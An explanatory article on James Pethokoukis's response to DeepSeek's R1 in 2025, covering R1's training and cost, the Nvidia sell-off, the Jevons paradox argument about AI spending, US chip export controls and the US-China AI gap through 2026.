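# James Pethokoukis on DeepSeek and cheap Chinese AI models in 2025

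## DeepSeek's R1 and the commentator who responded to it

James Pethokoukis is an American writer on economic policy who argues for faster economic growth and technological progress. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at less than a twentieth of the price. A week later investors sold technology shares heavily, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost about 17% of its value in a day. Pethokoukis responded on 28 January with *DeepSeek drama* (2025), a post in his newsletter. By then commentators were asking whether American companies were spending too much on computing, whether they still led China, whether US limits on chip sales had failed, and what this meant for AI rules in the US.

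### Pethokoukis and the Up Wing outlook

Pethokoukis is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. He analyses US economic policy there and hosts a podcast, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *James Pethokoukis*. He previously worked in financial journalism. The Breakthrough Institute's *James Pethokoukis* lists a Washington column for Reuters Breakingviews and, before that, a job as business editor of US News & World Report. In keeping with that background, his DeepSeek post opens with share prices and investment plans.

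His newsletter, "Faster, Please!", promotes "discovering, creating, and inventing a better world" through innovation and growth, according to its self-description, quoted in OSV's *Are You An Up Wing Thinker?* Pethokoukis calls this outlook Up Wing. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who called himself FM-2030, coined the term in the 1970s, and Pethokoukis traces his own version to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who turned to optimistic forecasting.

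*Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing* (Pethokoukis, 2022) gives the fullest short definition of "Up Wing." An Up Wing society believes that tomorrow can be better than today if people choose to make it so. It is also a "no pain, no gain" society that accepts uncomfortable change for fast growth through science, invention and new business. Down Wingers, in Pethokoukis's account, take stagnation for granted, see the economy as zero-sum and cannot imagine what jobs will replace those that robots take. He finds both kinds on the left and on the right.

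In his book *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), he turns this attitude into a rule for making decisions. The Daily Economy's review, *Building the Future the Past Promised*, quotes the two principles he contrasts. Under the precautionary principle, people hold back from significant activities until they fully understand the possible damage. The proactionary principle, which he prefers, "embraces uncertainty and risk as opportunities" and deals with harms as they appear. His proposals include deregulation and free trade, but also more public money for research and infrastructure, so he is not a strict libertarian.

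On Pethokoukis's premises, cheaper technology is good news, whoever makes it. But his 2022 essay also calls China a "rising geopolitical rival" and lists that rivalry among the shocks that give Up Wingers an opening to win Americans over. He counts the Moon landing and the Cold War policy of containment among America's past Up Wing achievements. He would therefore probably treat a cheap and capable Chinese model as a reason for America to speed up. This is an inference from what he wrote before R1 existed, and it has to be checked against his actual statements.

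### How V3 became R1

DeepSeek began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already used AI and large computing systems for trading. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, argues that the skills this required carried over well to building AI models. In December 2024 the company released V3, a general language model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, known as mixture of experts, saves a lot of computing.

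R1 has the same architecture as V3 but was trained further to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1*. They gave the base version of V3 questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had it write 16 answers to each without showing it how to reason. They scored the answers with simple rules that checked whether the result was correct and whether the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format.

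DeepSeek then graded each answer relative to its group, by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a grade of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older method usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

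The result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, the team went back to the V3 base, trained it on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They used the improved model to write about 600,000 samples of correct reasoning, and added about 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and translation. They then produced R1 by training the V3 base on all of these samples and doing another round of reinforcement learning.

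The research group Epoch AI analyzed R1's training and judged that most of the difficulty was in having a strong, cheap and fast base model. R1 surprised the public in January, but DeepSeek had developed most of its ingredients gradually during 2024.

### R1 against o1

In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". OpenAI had shown o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. A selection of the scores that Guo and colleagues report bears the description out, with exceptions:

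| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE Verified (real software problems, %) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, %) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

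The extra training doubled V3's score in competition mathematics but brought much less improvement in recall of facts, where o1 stayed far ahead. Epoch AI counted 11 measures on which DeepSeek gave figures for both R1 and o1, and o1 led on 6. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since laboratories tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, provided a more independent check. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

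DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, VentureBeat reported, or about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to profit margins rather than efficiency, because DeepSeek was selling close to cost while OpenAI took a large markup. It could not rule out that R1 was also somewhat cheaper to run.

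R1 was an open-weight model too. Its MIT licence let anyone download its parameters, run the model on their own machines, modify it and build products with it. DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source", though Ball points out that the company did not release its training data. It still published far more of its method than most leading American labs did at the time, and it added six smaller models, some of which could run on a good laptop.

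### What the $5.6 million paid for

Press reports and social media posts about R1 repeatedly cited a training cost of between $5.5 million and $6 million. That figure was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it in December. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, immediately singled it out as the most interesting detail of the release. Training V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5,576,000.

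Nearly all of that went on pre-training, in which V3 learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Context extension then taught it to handle longer documents, and a brief post-training stage turned it into a usable assistant. The last row of the table is a separate sum, which DeepSeek published later in a revised version of the R1 paper.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
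|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| Further training for R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating the V3 figure. Epoch AI tested it using the standard rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek's chips did that work in the stated time, they ran at only about 23% of their rated speed, which is unremarkable. Epoch AI concluded that the V3 figure was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

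So the arithmetic holds. The trouble lies in what people took it to mean. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek*, an instalment of his AI newsletter, complained that they were equating the computing bill for one V3 training run with the full cost of creating R1. The V3 figure excludes at least the following:

- the further training that produced R1, which adds only about 5%
- earlier research and failed or preliminary experiments
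- salaries, and the work of assembling the data
- the purchase of the hardware.

The hardware matters most here. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s rather than renting chips at $2 an hour. Mowshowitz reproduces a price list in which the H100, a close relative of the H800, costs $25,000. At that price, the chips would have cost about $51 million, not counting networking and buildings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion in all, including its stock of chips and its earlier research.

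Both $5.6 million and $1 billion can be right, because they measure different things. The $5.6 million is roughly what one more training run costs a company that already has the chips, staff and know-how, while $1 billion is closer to the cost of becoming such a company. A fair comparison with American models has to use the cost of a training run for both, and DeepSeek's advantage is then real but smaller. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the training cost of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, took about 11 times as many chip hours to train as V3.

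### The market fall and the politics of that week

By Monday 27 January, V3's cost had been public for a month and R1's price for a week, but DeepSeek now had a larger audience. By 26 January its app was first in Apple's list of most downloaded apps, just ahead of ChatGPT. That Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and shares in Broadcom, TSMC and other chip companies also fell, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss of any US company up to then, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Investors were betting that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little computing.

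Washington had just taken the opposite approach. On 21 January, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that intended to spend $500 billion on American AI infrastructure over four years, although CSET notes that only about $100 billion seemed to be committed. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of especially powerful models to disclose training details and safety-test results, and told his officials to draft a plan for American "dominance" in AI.

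Trump said that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Pethokoukis had held up in 2022 as a model of pro-growth politics, went further and called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported the remark on the day of the crash. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 set off a panic in America about a gap in space technology. The comparison fits the mood of late January better than it fits the model, because the Soviet Union had done something new, whereas DeepSeek had caught up with a product that OpenAI had shown four months earlier. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also denies that the release was a turning point.

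Pethokoukis' post appeared the next morning. He accepted that DeepSeek had reached "comparable AI performance" with cheaper, less advanced chips and inventive training methods, and he compared this with the $500 billion for Stargate. He was more careful than many about the cost, tying the $5.6 million to "the underlying V3 model", presenting it as DeepSeek's claim and breaking it down into roughly $5.3 million, $200,000 and $10,000. He added that some on Wall Street wanted more clarity about the figure and were far from ready to declare the AI infrastructure boom over. He himself predicted in the subtitle that greater efficiency would increase total spending on AI.

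## Would cheaper AI reduce spending on chips and data centres?

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025 expected each AI task to need fewer chips and assumed that the number of tasks would not grow enough to make up the difference. Pethokoukis challenged that assumption the next morning in a post titled *DeepSeek drama: The optimistic case for AI spending momentum*. According to its subtitle, the case rests on past experience and the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it.

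Only the title, subtitle and first three paragraphs of the post are free to read, and AEI does not appear to have republished it. In them Pethokoukis concedes that DeepSeek's "apparent breakthrough" has challenged the assumption that the best models need large numbers of expensive, power-hungry chips. He adds that the open release of R1 lets others build on the cheaper approach, so the savings could spread well beyond one Chinese company. The only precedent he names there is the paradox itself.

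Pethokoukis repeats Wall Street's doubts about DeepSeek's costs, but they don't quite fit his thesis. If the company had exaggerated its savings, American firms would keep buying chips because AI still needed them, and there would be no need for Jevons to explain it. The subtitle makes the stronger claim that spending will rise even if the savings are real.

Others were making the same case. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of" (Markman, 2026, *The Jevons Paradox*). On the day of Pethokoukis' post, Fortune (2025) quoted Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, calling the efficiency gain an "accelerant for AI workloads".

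### Coal, steam engines and elasticity

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the original argument in *The Coal Question* in 1865, when many people in Britain feared that the country would exhaust its coal. He argued that using coal more efficiently would increase consumption, and called some people's hope that better engines and furnaces would make it last "wholly a confusion of ideas".

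Jevons's main evidence was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. It "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", he wrote. Later engineers cut the waste. In 1769 an average engine could raise about 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal. James Watt's engine of 1776 could raise 21.6 million, and the average Cornish engine of 1830 about 43 million. Each improvement made steam worth using in more mines and factories.

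Jevons explained the mechanism using blast furnaces, which smelt iron. If furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. More iron comes to market, its price falls and customers buy more. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than before. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level while the industry's total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

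Jevons did not claim that using coal more efficiently always increases total consumption. He thought households could burn less coal and that most of what they saved would stay in the ground. He also conceded that the effect might not appear within a single industry, and relied on cheap iron to stimulate other industries. A passage he quoted attributes the growth of the iron trade only "in some part" to fuel savings.

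Whether total spending rises depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of using AI falls by 90%. Use then has to grow more than tenfold for spending to rise. With a constant elasticity *e*, use grows by a factor of 10 to the power *e*, and spending is a tenth of that factor times its old level:

| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
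|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as high | half |
| 1.0 | 10 times as high | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as high | double |

A modest difference in the elasticity of demand therefore determines whether spending halves or doubles, so only evidence about demand can settle whether the Jevons paradox applies to AI.

Evidence from other markets gives Pethokoukis's argument limited support. In an essay published within weeks of R1's release, Epoch AI agreed with his conclusion but thought the analogy could mislead. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency lowers total energy use. More economical cars mostly save fuel, whereas more efficient use of water has often raised consumption. The Economist made a similar objection in an article excerpted on The Living Library as *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*. It called the argument a bet on the level of demand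 and noted that only 5% of American firms were then using AI.

As computing got cheaper, spending on computers first rose and then fell as a share of US GDP. The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computation, after inflation, fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. According to Epoch AI, spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, but the share fell after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that demand became saturated, since few people want a second mobile phone, however good phones become.

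Epoch AI expected AI to escape this pattern only if it could replace human labour on a large scale. Companies would then move money from wages to computing. Wages and other labour income make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, which leaves room for a hundredfold increase in hardware spending. But if AI stalled at the level of early-2025 chatbots, Epoch AI expected greater efficiency to eventually reduce spending.

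### What companies spent after R1

The largest buyers of AI chips did not cut back. Within two weeks of the market fall, they defended their plans for new data centres in their earnings reports, according to The Japan Times (2025). Their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, has nearly tripled in two years. The table combines figures from two posts on Platformonomics, which tracks this spending: *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and the October 2026 update by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The 2024 figures and Amazon's 2025 figure were calculated from the growth rates and shares in those posts.

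| Capital spending, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (company forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 83 | about 134 | 220 |
| Google | about 53 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | about 39 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | about 76 | 118 | 170 |
| **Total** | **about 250** | **about 416** | **720–740** |

Other counts give different totals but show the same trend. Bloomberg's total for 2025 was only $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), probably because Bloomberg treats leased equipment differently. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a total of more than $720 billion for 2026. These totals also include spending on warehouses and other things that have little to do with AI, especially at Amazon.

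Nvidia's sales measure demand for chips more directly. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the autumn quarter of 2025, up 62% from a year earlier, which implies about $35 billion in autumn 2024. For the same quarter of 2026 it reported $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, so its quarterly revenue had more than tripled in two years.

Pethokoukis was therefore right that total spending would rise, and the investors who expected a drop in chip purchases were wrong.

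### Why the increase does not prove the mechanism

Lower prices may have increased use, but that is only one of several possible explanations for these numbers. To isolate the effect of price, we would need to know how much use would have grown if prices had fallen but the models had stayed the same. But the models improved greatly after January 2025, and people will pay for a better product even if its price hasn't fallen.

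More efficient training can also raise spending, even if the number of users doesn't grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training has fallen by a factor of about three each year. A company can keep the savings or spend the same money on a better model. Epoch AI thought that V3's main innovations would also work in much larger training runs, which gave American labs a reason to carry them out.

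Reasoning models and agents increase the computing needed for each request. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of intermediate work before giving a short answer, and an agent, which is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, may call such a model hundreds of times. A finished task can therefore cost more even as the price per word falls.

Spending is also rising for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) describes the four companies' plans as a pursuit of dominance in a young market. A company that fears losing that market may build more than present demand justifies. Higher memory prices also raise spending without adding computing power. Amazon cited the rising cost of memory chips when it raised its 2026 forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion,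 according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

But The Economist's worry about weak demand has not come true so far. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had grown by 48% in a year, and that Google Cloud's had more than doubled. Microsoft did lower its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but it blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late.

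Meta's AI product Muse is a similar case to Savery's engine. Meta told investors that Muse takes a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It presents this as the way to make Muse profitable at scale, and has not lowered its spending plans. This follows Jevons' logic, but for now it is a company's forecast about its own product. Overall, the evidence for Pethokoukis' forecast is stronger than the evidence for his explanation of it.

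### Cheap AI and the labs' profits

Higher spending on AI need not raise profits for the companies that make it. Nadella used the word "commodity" cheerfully, but buyers can get a commodity from many sellers at much the same price. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, argued in January 2025 that an open-weight model that spreads through the industry drives down costs and undercuts rivals who charge for theirs. That had been Meta's strategy, and DeepSeek had now done the same to Meta for far less money. The asset manager AAM also saw a threat to the big AI companies' business models, though it expected their most advanced models to sustain demand for computing.

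The earlier example shows how both could happen. Suppose a lab sells a million answers at $1 each and spends 40 cents on computing for each one, earning $600,000 before other costs. Competition then pushes the price down to 10 cents, while greater efficiency cuts the computing cost to 8 cents. With an elasticity of 1.3, customers buy about 20 million answers. Their total spending doubles to $2 million and the computing bill quadruples to $1.6 million. The customers and the chip supplier gain, but the lab's earnings before other costs fall to $400,000.

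Epoch AI estimated that R1's low price came more from a thin profit margin than from efficiency. Cutting the margin doesn't change the number of chips needed for each answer, so any extra use the lower price attracts adds to demand for chips. A price war between labs could therefore be better for Nvidia than a gain in efficiency.

*DeepSeek drama* is about total spending, so Pethokoukis could accept all of this without giving up his thesis. It matters more to anyone who read the post as a case for buying shares. *Jevons Paradox Does Not Support a Bullish Thesis for AI Tech Stocks* (2025) disputed the claim behind that reading, that cheaper AI must mean more business for the same suppliers. Users benefit from a price war. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), Alex Rampell of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz treated the Chinese model as good news for the country.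 Pethokoukis' Up Wing premises imply something similar.

### Financing worries in autumn 2026

Pethokoukis believed that company valuations reflected solid profits and "fortress-like balance sheets" rather than blind exuberance, according to a colleague writing for AEI when forecasters expected global AI spending to pass $375 billion for the year. The colleague separately argued that companies were funding most of their AI investment from cash flow rather than borrowing.

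That cushion has become much thinner. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined figure for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell 70%, from $209 billion in the year to autumn 2025 to $62 billion in the year to autumn 2026. Together they could still cover their investment from their own operations over the full year, but in the latest quarter only Microsoft could. The other three had to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere, although a European fine and a large bill for chip inventory contributed to Google's shortfall.

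The companies have also promised to spend much more in future. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Meta disclosed $279 billion of future data-centre leases that summer, up from $183 billion a quarter earlier. These contracts are hard to reverse if demand falls short, and they do not appear in capital spending figures until later, if at all.

Investors reacted unevenly to the October results. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13% in the company's worst trading day ever, erasing about $500 billion of its value. Nvidia had lost somewhat more in January 2025, when investors feared that AI companies would need too few chips. Now investors worried that the companies were spending too much, and Alphabet's shares also fell because Google's search revenue had grown more slowly than analysts expected. Amazon's shares dropped about 7%,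 while Microsoft's rose about 4% after its strong cloud results.

None of this has yet reduced the companies' spending plans. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Google also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in total that year.

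## American labs' lead and the controls on chip exports

American companies can plan spending on that scale partly because they can buy the best chips. Chinese companies can't, because since October 2022 the US has limited the AI chips that Nvidia and others may sell them. DeepSeek's success therefore raised doubts about American policy as well as American share prices. If a Chinese lab could match OpenAI's o1 on inferior hardware, American labs might be losing their lead, and the limits on chip sales might be useless.

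Pethokoukis accepted the premise of that worry, that DeepSeek had matched American performance with less advanced chips. But he did not say in the free part of his January post what this meant for the American lead or the export controls.

### What he said about competing with China

No verdict by Pethokoukis on the chip controls has turned up from 2025, nor has any response to that year's later Chinese models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen series. He may have given his view in the many issues of his newsletter that only paying subscribers can read. His free writing that year dealt with Chinese competition more generally.

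In *Bracing for China Shock 2.0* (2025), Pethokoukis discussed a proposal by David Autor and Gordon Hanson, the economists who had documented how American regions lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. They now feared a second shock, in advanced technology, and cited research in which China led the US in 57 of 64 critical technologies in 2019–2023, up from three in 2003–2007. Among other things, they wanted Washington to coordinate trade restrictions with its allies and to back strategic industries, including chips, as a venture capitalist would, accepting that many investments would fail.

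Pethokoukis thought trying to "out-China China with centralized planning" was a high-risk bet, since politics and lobbying could misdirect the money. He preferred tax credits for research, skilled immigration, science education and support for research universities, which a 2019 review of innovation policy had ranked highest. He noted that some centre-right economists would accept stronger tools where national security was at stake. The newsletter's reading list linked to two articles about Nvidia's chip sales to China, but he didn't comment on them.

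A week later, in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025), he credited the White House with honestly presenting its AI Action Plan as an attempt to ensure American dominance. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. He plainly thinks the lead is worth having, but we can't tell from any of this whether he thought R1 had reduced it.

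His AEI colleagues were more direct. On the day of the market fall, Rinehart (2025) observed in *AI's Emerging Paradox* that DeepSeek had kept up with the industry's leaders despite "stringent U.S. chip export controls". He thought this challenged the assumption that only well-funded Western companies could do the most advanced work. AEI's *Lessons from China's DeepSeek* (2025) described the release as a wake-up call. Pethokoukis may not share these views.

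### The H800 and the dates of the rules

DeepSeek's H800 chips calculate about as fast as the H100, which Nvidia sold elsewhere, but exchange data with other chips less than half as fast. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules of October 2022, which restricted chips that were fast at both. Slower data exchange hampers training because engineers have to spread a large model over many chips that constantly share their results. Slower calculation would have hampered it much more.

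A year later the US closed this gap by setting a limit on performance alone. By then DeepSeek had its H800s, according to RUSI. Washington has since changed course several times:

| Date | What the US did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips that combine fast calculation with fast connections. The H800 stayed legal. |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to the H800. Nvidia then offered China a weaker chip, the H20. |
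| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20. |
| Summer 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, later in return for a 15% fee. |
| December 2025 | Agreed to allow the much stronger H200, in return for 25%. |

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the second set of rules, but trained it on chips that the first set allowed and the second banned. V3 is therefore good evidence that the first rules set the limit in the wrong place. It is weak evidence about the stricter limit, because DeepSeek had not yet worked under it for long.

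### Did the controls backfire?

Two days after the market fall, Brookings published John Villasenor's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*. He argued that if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate, the controls could "in some respects have the opposite of their intended effect". Chinese engineers had to work with far less computing power than Americans, so they were finding methods that Americans had no pressing reason to look for. For example, to cope with the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic between chips.

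*DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also presented R1 as proof of how quickly China could innovate around hardware limits. It noted that, at about the same time, three other Chinese labs had announced models that they said could match o1. R Street's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* concluded that export controls had limits and warned against going much further. Senator Josh Hawley had just proposed banning all imports and exports of AI technology to and from China, with prison terms for offenders.

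Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek's success depended on the chips that Washington was trying to withhold. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) credited the company with using its hardware well but found that it still needed highly sophisticated chips and had exploited gaps and delays in the rules. In an interview before R1 came out, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Money has never been the problem for us"; the problem was the ban on advanced chips. His statement deserves some weight because he had little to gain from praising American policy, though a founder may also find it convenient to blame outsiders for his company's limits.

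The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also explained why the controls would take years to work. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and reach customers. Until then, a company with older chips can compensate through clever engineering or by paying more for electricity. But its stockpile ages while its American rivals move on to chips it can't legally buy, and the gap between their chips grows with each generation.

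This argument assumes that China can't make good substitutes. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) judged that it couldn't yet. The 910B, released in 2022 by Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, performed only 1.2 times as well as the company's first Ascend 910, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. RAND attributed DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips for V3 to this weakness. It also described a serious failure of enforcement, in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, had produced at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for Huawei. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, examined DeepSeek and Huawei together in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and drew on that report in testimony to the House of Representatives.

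Dario Amodei of Anthropic defended the controls in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that labs use efficiency gains to train smarter models rather than to cut their budgets, so the number of chips still matters. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and stands to gain from the controls, but readers can check his reasoning without trusting him.

Suppose an American lab has 100,000 chips, a Chinese lab has 10,000, and a new method makes each chip three times as productive. If both labs use the method, they have the equivalent of 300,000 and 30,000 chips. The American lab is still ahead by ten to one, and the absolute difference has tripled. If the Chinese lab keeps the method to itself, the ratio falls to about 3.3 to one. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could copy them.

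However, more efficient methods make it harder to deny China a particular capability, even though they leave the country with more chips ahead at the frontier. If some dangerous or valuable task needs the equivalent of 25,000 chips, the Chinese lab could not do it before and now can. The larger American lead doesn't help if the controls were meant to keep China from doing that task at all. So the two camps disagree partly about what the controls are for.

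Pethokoukis' forecast about spending fits the defenders' reading better. If efficiency raises demand for chips, as he expected from the Jevons paradox, then chips remain scarce and valuable, and a country that can't buy enough of them is at a growing disadvantage. This is an inference from his premises, and it doesn't make him a supporter of the controls. Someone who thinks chips are valuable may want American companies to sell more of them, and his book includes free trade among its proposals.

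### How far behind Chinese models are

In early 2026, most estimates still put American labs comfortably ahead. In April, the US government's AI testing centre judged that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The same month, Kyle Chan put the gap at "several months or more" in his testimony to a House committee, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

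Then in mid-July, Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 and promised to release it as an open-weight model within days. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, the blind-comparison site where R1 had once shared first place, and its price was 40% lower. *Kimi K3*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, lowered its estimate of the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

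In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, Pethokoukis conceded that there "might be a way" in which the Axios headline was true, but argued that the best American models "still lead on broader measures". He placed K3 at about the level of Opus 4.8 and probably a little above it. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it the month before, and he took that difference as "a broad sense of the current US lead". By his reckoning, America was ahead by roughly one model generation, though he did not estimate the lead in months. He worried more about American opposition to new data centres, which he thought would delight Chinese AI firms.

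His estimate agrees with the others in direction. It also makes the summer of 2026 look rather like January 2025, when DeepSeek matched o1 four months after OpenAI first showed it. In between, Chinese labs fell further behind and then caught up again. Interconnects attributes R1 to a quick switch to reasoning models, but K3 to steady work on data, algorithms and scale. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* adds that several recent Chinese models are approaching several trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion. That weakens the idea that Chinese labs have learned from scarcity to do without large amounts of computing.

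As the gap has narrowed, customers have used Chinese models more. In May 2026, users of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, processed about as many tokens with the top Chinese labs' models as with the top American labs' models. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. If the totals were equal in May, the Chinese total in June was about 1.8 times the American one. OpenRouter's customers choose among many models and are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses, so these figures overstate the shift in the wider market.

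### The gap in computing power

America's advantage in computing is much larger than its advantage in models. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan compares this with the $650 billion that the big American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

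Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at AEI, compared US and Chinese production in a podcast interview with Pethokoukis in August 2026, published in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*. He estimated that the US system makes about 20 times as much computing power as China's, and that by 2028 it could make eight times as many chipsets. China could then meet about a third of its own demand. Fedasiuk warned that the ratio depends on whether one counts chips, electricity or calculations, so the fall from 20 to eight is only a rough guide.

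Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one and says it is growing. The two estimates are compatible because Fedasiuk counts new production, while the blog counts all the computing power each side has. America's share of the total keeps rising as long as it adds chips at more than ten times China's rate, even while China's factories catch up.

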